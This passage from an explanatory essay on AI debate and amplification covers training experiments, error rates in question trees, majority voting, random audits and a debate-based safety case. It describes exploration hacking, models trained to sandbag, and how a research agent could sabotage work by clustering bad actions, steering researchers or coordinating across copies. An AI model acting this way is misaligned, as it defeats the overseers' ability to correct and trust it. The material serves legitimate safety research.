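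In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and Bob answered close to 50% at every level, even though he could see the whole passage. Such uniform answers give little information about which branch to check.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory do not necessarily produce honest players in training, and they call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that the failure is structural. The models were small, the stronger model's verdicts were noisy, and nothing rewarded Alice for splitting claims sensibly. If Alice barely changed, training never came near the equilibrium the theorem describes, so the experiment can't show how players behave there. Bob's training also differed from the published protocol, because he received verdicts on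 individual subclaims instead of simply losing whatever Alice gained.

Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computation, and they did not include obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. They evaluated the untrained players on 300 held-out questions from the same benchmark but did not test the trained players on trees deeper than those in training. A deeper test would have meant little, since the trained players did not learn the shallow game.

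### A subject on which the critic gives way

Brown, Kirch and colleagues came closer to testing an unseen branch. They studied exploration hacking, in which a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it. In a debate, a critic could avoid challenging claims on one subject and so never learn to challenge them.

They produced such a critic artificially by training a model with eight billion parameters to accept whatever its opponent said about health while remaining critical on other subjects. The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the researchers kept only those the model could answer correctly by itself. The opponent was a fixed program that lied half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the critic for distinguishing lies from true answers.

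The critic's reward depended on how good the judge was. A perfect judge always penalised the critic for accepting a lie about health, while the weakest did so only 10% of the time. Even under the weakest judge, honesty was slightly better for the critic, which earned 1 for catching a lie and 0.9 on average for accepting it.

At the start, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health, compared with 56% before it had learned to give way. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving. A critic without the habit of giving way had reached about 90% much earlier. With weaker judges, the gap between the two critics was larger. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much of this came from the smaller penalty and how much from its randomness. Because the researchers had given the critic this habit themselves, the experiment shows how long such a habit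 can last, but not whether a model would adopt one by itself.

The critic could recover because training included health questions. A second experiment tested what happens without them. Brown and colleagues took a model with 30 billion parameters, taught it to give wrong answers on every subject, then trained it through debates against itself. In some runs, its instructions were to keep answering health questions badly. In the normal mixture, about 14% of the questions were about health, or roughly 4,600 of the 32,768 debates in a run.

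Without the instruction, the model recovered on health almost as well when it was trained to answer correctly only on other subjects as when training included health questions. With the instruction, training on other subjects hardly helped with health. In the normal mixture, the model improved more slowly on health than on other subjects, but when half of the questions were about health, it improved on both at the same rate.

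The model did not deceive the judge. Its attempts to answer badly were clumsy, and judges usually penalised them. Brown and colleagues call what happened generalisation splitting. On health questions, the model began by reasoning about the instruction, which put it in a different situation from the one where it had learned to answer correctly. An unrelated step, writing a haiku before answering health questions, did not have the same effect. The researchers say they don't fully understand the mechanism and that another explanation may be better.

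Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to answer wrongly, but in their experiment training overcame the instruction. The instruction applied to every problem, so every training example pushed against it. Training puts far less pressure on a debater that behaves badly only on rare or unchecked questions.

The second experiment is both hopeful and worrying for question trees. Good behaviour transferred almost completely to a subject absent from training, as long as the model approached that subject in the same way as the others. Most of the transfer disappeared when the model treated the subject differently. Training on more health questions fixed this, but the researchers had to know which subject to add. The transfer was also easier than it would be for a question nobody can answer, because the model had known the right answers before it learned to give wrong ones.

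### Do debates break down after a few turns?

The debates in these experiments were short, but the hardest questions may need paths of 20 or 30 turns. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when models reason back and forth as opponents, they "can't get beyond a couple of turns". He attributed this to a decay in accuracy and contrasted it with human debates, which can last for hours and include hundreds of points.

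Irving gave no measurements in the interview, and the training experiments offer only indirect evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' work, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge, which was already reliable. With the weakened judge, the reply raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. This is some evidence that a reply can help, but Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations against Bob, so the benefit may not have come from better reasoning.

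Brown and colleagues found that more rounds of debate slowed the model's recovery, slightly on ordinary subjects and more on health. This fits Irving's remark, but Brown and colleagues suggest the slowdown on ordinary subjects may have another cause, since a single reward at the end of a long debate gives little information about which turn earned it. In the 2026 pixel game, two turns also worked better than four in nearly every comparison between trained judges. The players in that game searched for their moves and used no language, so a breakdown in verbal reasoning cannot explain the result.

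None of these comparisons covers debates of 20 turns, or separates the length of the debate from the difficulty of learning to debate. Counting primes would be a cleaner test, because a program can compute the correct count for every range in the tree. Researchers could train debaters on ranges that take ten rounds to resolve, then test them on ranges that take 20 and record the round of the first mistake. They could also leave out one part of the number line during training and let a new opponent steer debates into it.

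## How much damage do the remaining errors do, and what can limit it?

Even a low error rate can spoil a large tree. A binary tree of 2,047 nodes has ten levels below the top question and 1,024 leaves. If a model gets each node right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that every node is right is

0.999^2047 ≈ 0.13.

A tree of this size contains about two wrong nodes on average. With ten more levels, it contains about 2,100, and the chance that it has no errors is practically zero.

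### When a wrong node does no harm

A wrong node makes the top answer wrong only if it changes the answer above it, which changes the one above that, and so on to the top. How often this happens depends on how the answers combine.

In the worst case, the question at every node is whether the number of "yes" answers below it is odd. Each error then changes the top answer, unless another error changes it back. In the tree of 2,047 nodes, the top answer would be right 50.8% of the time.

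Many questions can still be answered correctly when an answer below them is wrong. Suppose a transit plan is affordable only if construction and running costs are both within budget. If the running costs are too high, a mistake about construction doesn't change the answer. If a wrong answer changes the one above it half the time, an error ten levels down has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the top. That level has 1,024 nodes, so it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the top question's error rate. Each of the 11 levels adds the same amount, so the top answer is wrong only about 1.1% of the time. If a wrong answer changes the one above it only a quarter of the time, the top answer is wrong about 0.2% of the time, however deep the tree is.

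These calculations treat all nodes alike, but some matter much more than others. A wrong passenger estimate for one of 200 bus routes will rarely change which design is better, while a misunderstanding of what the city wants could ruin the whole comparison. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one weak point like this. For example, a debater may start by spelling out the problem in more detail, and a mistake there undermines all the evidence that follows. The institute's researchers suspect that accidental mistakes do less harm at such points than deliberate ones, but they list making this idea precise as an open problem.

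### Voting at every node

Computer engineers deal with unreliable components by doing each calculation several times and taking the majority result. If three independent answers at a node each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. This raises the chance that all 2,047 nodes are right from 13% to 99.4%, but uses three times as much computation.

In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this for amplification, called reliability amplification, which is meant to stop failures from building up over the rounds of training. Three copies of the model discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every answer it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the answers with the most votes.

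Suppose each copy in a group of three has an independent 1% chance of being bad. At least two copies would be bad in about 0.03% of groups, and exactly one would be bad in about 2.9%. If the good copies couldn't recognise the bad proposal, the system would pick it in a third of the groups with one bad copy, and the overall failure rate would be about 1%, the same as for a single copy. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3%.

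Whether this is enough depends on how reliable the model was initially. Suppose a round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and ideal voting follows. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then drops to 0.03%, so the next round starts with a lower rate. A failure rate of 1% rises to 10% and drops only to 2.8%. Errors shrink with every round if the initial failure rate is below about a third of a percent, and grow if it is above that.

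Voting is harder on open-ended questions, which may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one. Voting does not help if copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good. Plans with several steps are also difficult, because three copies may each propose the first step of a different plan. The two copies that lose the vote may not know how to continue the winning plan, so the group depends on a single copy again. To avoid this, the copies would have to agree on a shared plan. They would also have to be about equally capable, because a bad copy much cleverer than the others might mislead them.

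Voting increases the error rate on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If the model fails on a question 60% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts fails 65% of the time.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning models had failed at about eight discs. They used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, and used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, for each move. Each call received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

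The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

The mathematics is the same as for two gamblers who bet until one of them is ruined. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, and assume that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is

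1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right (p = 99.9%) and the winner needs a lead of three votes (k = 3), the chance of a mistake on any one move is about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 0.1%. With a lead of only two votes, the system finishes without a mistake about 35% of the time. With a single answer per move, its chance of doing so is about 1 in 10^456. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task of a billion moves would not need many more votes.

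This is strong evidence that voting can stop errors from building up over a very long task. But the experiment avoided most of the other difficulties of a question tree. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the task, every step was the same kind, and votes counted as the same only if they matched exactly. In preliminary experiments, they also had models propose and vote on ways to split a problem, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

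The errors were not fully independent, even in this simple task. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. When the researchers let long and badly formatted answers count as votes, both were wrong much more often. Discarding those answers removed some of the extra errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

A smaller test before the full run had not revealed this. The researchers had tested the model twice on each of 10,000 random moves, and it got none wrong both times. If 30 moves in the whole puzzle were unusually hard, a sample of that size would miss all of them about three times in four.

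### Voters that make the same mistake

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model of shared errors. With a fixed probability, all the voters at a node give the same answer. Otherwise they vote independently.

If this probability is 10%, the chance of getting the entire tree of 2,047 nodes right falls from 99.4% to 81%. Even a thousand voters at every node would raise this only to about 81.5%, because all the voters make the remaining errors together.

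Real language models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often than the third of the time expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Two closely related models agreed 97% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. But more accurate models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can still fall as models improve.

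Consulting models from several companies does not get rid of shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) took a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 voters who were each right 70% of the time would be right on about 95% of yes-or-no questions. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

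Liu and colleagues also studied what happens when votes pass up through many levels and some are reversed on the way. Each node takes the majority of the messages it receives and sends the result to the node above. With three messages per node and independent errors, answers slightly better than chance improve at each level, up to a ceiling, as long as fewer than one message in six is reversed. If the voters act as a single voter half the time, the limit falls to one in ten. Beyond the limit, each extra level brings the result closer to a coin toss. These limits do not carry over directly to a tree of sub-questions, because all the nodes in the study's trees vote on the same question and the researchers tested the theory only in simulations.

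Making the voters more different should help. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each call or adding noise to it, in case a particular phrasing caused the mistake. This would not correct an error that the model makes however the question is worded.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar questions

A model's mistakes can also lead to questions it never trained on. Suppose X badly underestimates what a new tram line will cost. The human predictor might then generate a question about how the city should spend the money left over. No session with accurate sub-answers would have included that question, so the predictor has not been trained to continue from it.

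The effect on a long task can be large. Suppose a model imitates an expert over 100 steps and makes a mistake 1% of the time in situations that the expert would have reached. If it recovered immediately each time, it would average one mistake per task. If every mistake instead led to unfamiliar situations where it got all the remaining steps wrong, it would average about 37 mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method for correcting this in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and it works as follows:

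1. Train the learner on examples of what the expert does.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

The learner then practises recovering from its own mistakes. Amplification includes something similar, because H's sessions with X continue throughout training.

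DAgger needs an expert who knows what to do in every situation the learner reaches. On questions nobody can judge, its labels would have to come from amplification or debate, and would include whatever errors those methods leave. The learner also has to reach a situation before anyone can label it. KataGo rarely got into trouble with rings in its own games of Go, and an opponent had to lead it into those positions.

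### What random audits can show

An auditor can estimate how many errors remain by checking nodes at random. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 nodes and finds no errors. If the error rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Finding one error would raise that upper limit to about 0.16%.

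A tree of 2^30 nodes with an error rate of 0.1% has about 1.07 million wrong nodes. To show with 95% confidence that a tree of this size has none, the auditor would have to check 95% of it.

The errors may also be concentrated in one branch. A branch that starts ten levels below the top of this tree contains about a million nodes. If every node in it were wrong, 3,000 random checks across the tree would still have about a 5% chance of missing the branch. The auditor could instead make 100 checks on each of the 30 levels, which would cover the upper levels more thoroughly. But if 100 checks on a large level found no errors, the auditor could only conclude that the error rate on that level is probably below about 3%.

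An audit also assumes that the auditor can tell whether an answer is right. Judging answers is easiest at the leaves, which make up half of a binary tree, and hardest near the top, where a mistake is often more serious. The audit further assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not someone is checking.

Even an accurate error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors could do. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but in the worst case the model is capable enough to choose where they occur. Such a model could answer 99.9% of questions correctly and give wrong answers only to the questions that matter most.

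### The safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline what such an argument would need if a developer had trained a slightly superhuman system by debate. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results.

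The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A separate copy advises the researchers but can't run any code. The developers have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
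2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, online training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody can test the second claim by checking the agent's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and then argue that the process is usually right.

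The second part could fail even if the first holds. The judges may share a bias, or the right answer may depend on a researcher's instinct that nobody can turn into an argument. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches. Judges who see only one leaf at a time would not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against it. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good enough human judgements to be among the hardest parts of the case.

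They say plainly that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Its value is that it shows which pieces of evidence are missing.

### Exploration guarantees

The first claim fails if a debater has a better strategy that it never tries. Suppose Bob knows a decisive objection but uses it in only one debate in a million. In a training run of 32,768 debates, he would have about a 3% chance of using it even once. His reward would level off, and training would appear complete.

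If the model did this deliberately, it would be exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to resist training in this way can succeed, and that researchers can detect simple forms of it. It did not show that models develop this behaviour on their own.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to get one, but they suggest several approaches. Developers could estimate how much reward a stronger model ought to find by sampling many answers from a weaker, trusted model and keeping the best. They could look inside the network for signs that some further training data would raise its reward sharply. Or they could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that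 she was not holding back.

That last test resembles the attacks on frozen copies of KataGo, which found serious weaknesses. The test is less convincing if Bob is another copy of the same model, because Bob might be holding back too.

An advantage of an exploration guarantee over looking for bad intentions is that developers don't have to decide what counts as scheming, only whether the model could have earned a lot more reward. This only helps if the reward is right, because a model that explores thoroughly will also find any way to win by misleading the judge.

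Buhl and colleagues treat exploration hacking as the main way training could settle on the wrong equilibrium, but they call this mostly a hunch. Training can also get stuck without exploration hacking. KataGo, for example, overlooked strong moves without any sign that it was hiding them.

### Online training and the cost of errors

The third claim relies on *online training*. While the agent is in use, the developers keep using debate to judge its answers and actions, and keep retraining it with the same rewards as before. If the questions change and the agent starts making new mistakes, the debates should reveal them and the next round of training should correct them. This is close to DAgger, with debate in place of the expert.

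If the training objective were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be of order

ρk√T.

- T is the total number of decisions.
- k is the delay before retraining, here counted in decisions.
- ρ is the most that any single decision can cost. (In prover-estimator debate, the same letter measured stability.)

Suppose the agent can lose at most 1 unit on a single decision, is retrained every 100 decisions, and makes a million decisions. Ignoring the constant, it loses at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit on total loss is only ten times as high, so the limit per decision falls to 0.01. Retraining twice as often would halve both limits.

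Debate leaves some errors even after training, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

If ε′ is 0.1%, the second term is only 1,000 units after a million decisions. But it grows in proportion to T, and after ten billion decisions both terms are ten million units. From then on, most of the loss comes from errors that more training of the same kind does not remove.

These limits are useful only in *low-stakes* settings, where ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could destroy the company, ρ would be the value of the company. The formula would still hold, but losing the company would be within the limit, and retraining afterwards would be too late.

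The fourth claim is that the research agent's setting is tolerant enough of errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that successful sabotage would require Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one session. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, and Z is ten. Ten or more bad actions would then occur in about one session in nine million.

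If the agent chooses when to misbehave, the same error rate gives far less protection. It could behave perfectly in nine sessions out of ten and take ten bad actions in the other. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but one session in ten would contain enough bad actions for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, but a developer would also have to rule out this kind of clustering. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several sessions, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because they reason alike.

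As an extra check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates several times whether it contains false claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate misses a serious flaw 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, all five of five debates will miss it in one case in 100,000. But if the checker has a blind spot for that flaw, five debates may be no better than one.

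### What could work when one error is too many

In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims don't hold. The developers can't wait for a mistake and then correct it, and a single error may cause a catastrophe.

One proposal from Buhl and colleagues is to generate many possible actions and use debate to assess them before the agent acts. Another, described by UK AISI, is to average over many outputs, so that no single response takes effect by itself. Both would reduce the harm from occasional, unrelated mistakes. But if the model makes the same mistake in every candidate, averaging won't remove it.

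Buhl and colleagues also hope that the tools needed for the first two claims would help with the others. If developers could find the situations where a model behaves badly, they could add them to its training before using the model. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people are less likely to overlook severe errors than minor ones, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. They say they are far from confident in any of this.

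Some harm may not involve a detectable error. Pfau describes a model that gives reasonable advice every time but always steers researchers away from one promising direction, or leaves small openings in the code that it could use later. A model could choose among a potentially huge number of good answers for its own purposes. Making it choose completely at random would prevent this, but he thinks training a model to do so is intractable when there are so many possible answers. His team has been looking for a game that would make the model's choices look random to a limited set of tests.

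### Progress in 2026

The sketch lists better debate protocols as one of its main open problems, and several results from 2026 concern the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. Besides the corrected theorem, Li and colleagues connect stability with fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can reverse its output. The measure is about 2 for the majority verdict of 99 studies that all agree, and 99 for a conclusion that needs all 99 to be right. This connection lets researchers use existing mathematics to study which arguments debate can handle.

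*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a different kind of protocol, in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state before each question. For the largest calculations, checking the answer this way took the verifier less work than calculating it directly, but the prover did about 60 times as much work as the direct calculation required. The verifier could also have estimated the answers without any prover, because the test calculations were majorities over random samples. The paper presents the experiment only as a proof of concept.

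There is also more evidence on training. The sketch called for models that deliberately exhibit exploration hacking, so that researchers could test ways to prevent it, and the 2026 experiments provide some of these models. The year's training experiments did not settle whether debate training reliably reaches an equilibrium, another question raised in the sketch.

One idea for handling human error, from the discussion of UK AISI's agenda, is to assume that judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The debate would then test whether errors on that share could reverse the final answer. If they could, the debate would output "uncertain". This is a weaker assumption than that judges are unbiased, but someone still has to estimate how large the share is.

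The last open problem is how far honest answers lead to good behaviour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows, for example, that a debater can be honest and follow all the rules of its task, yet still reveal information in the transcript that its developers did not want it to disclose.
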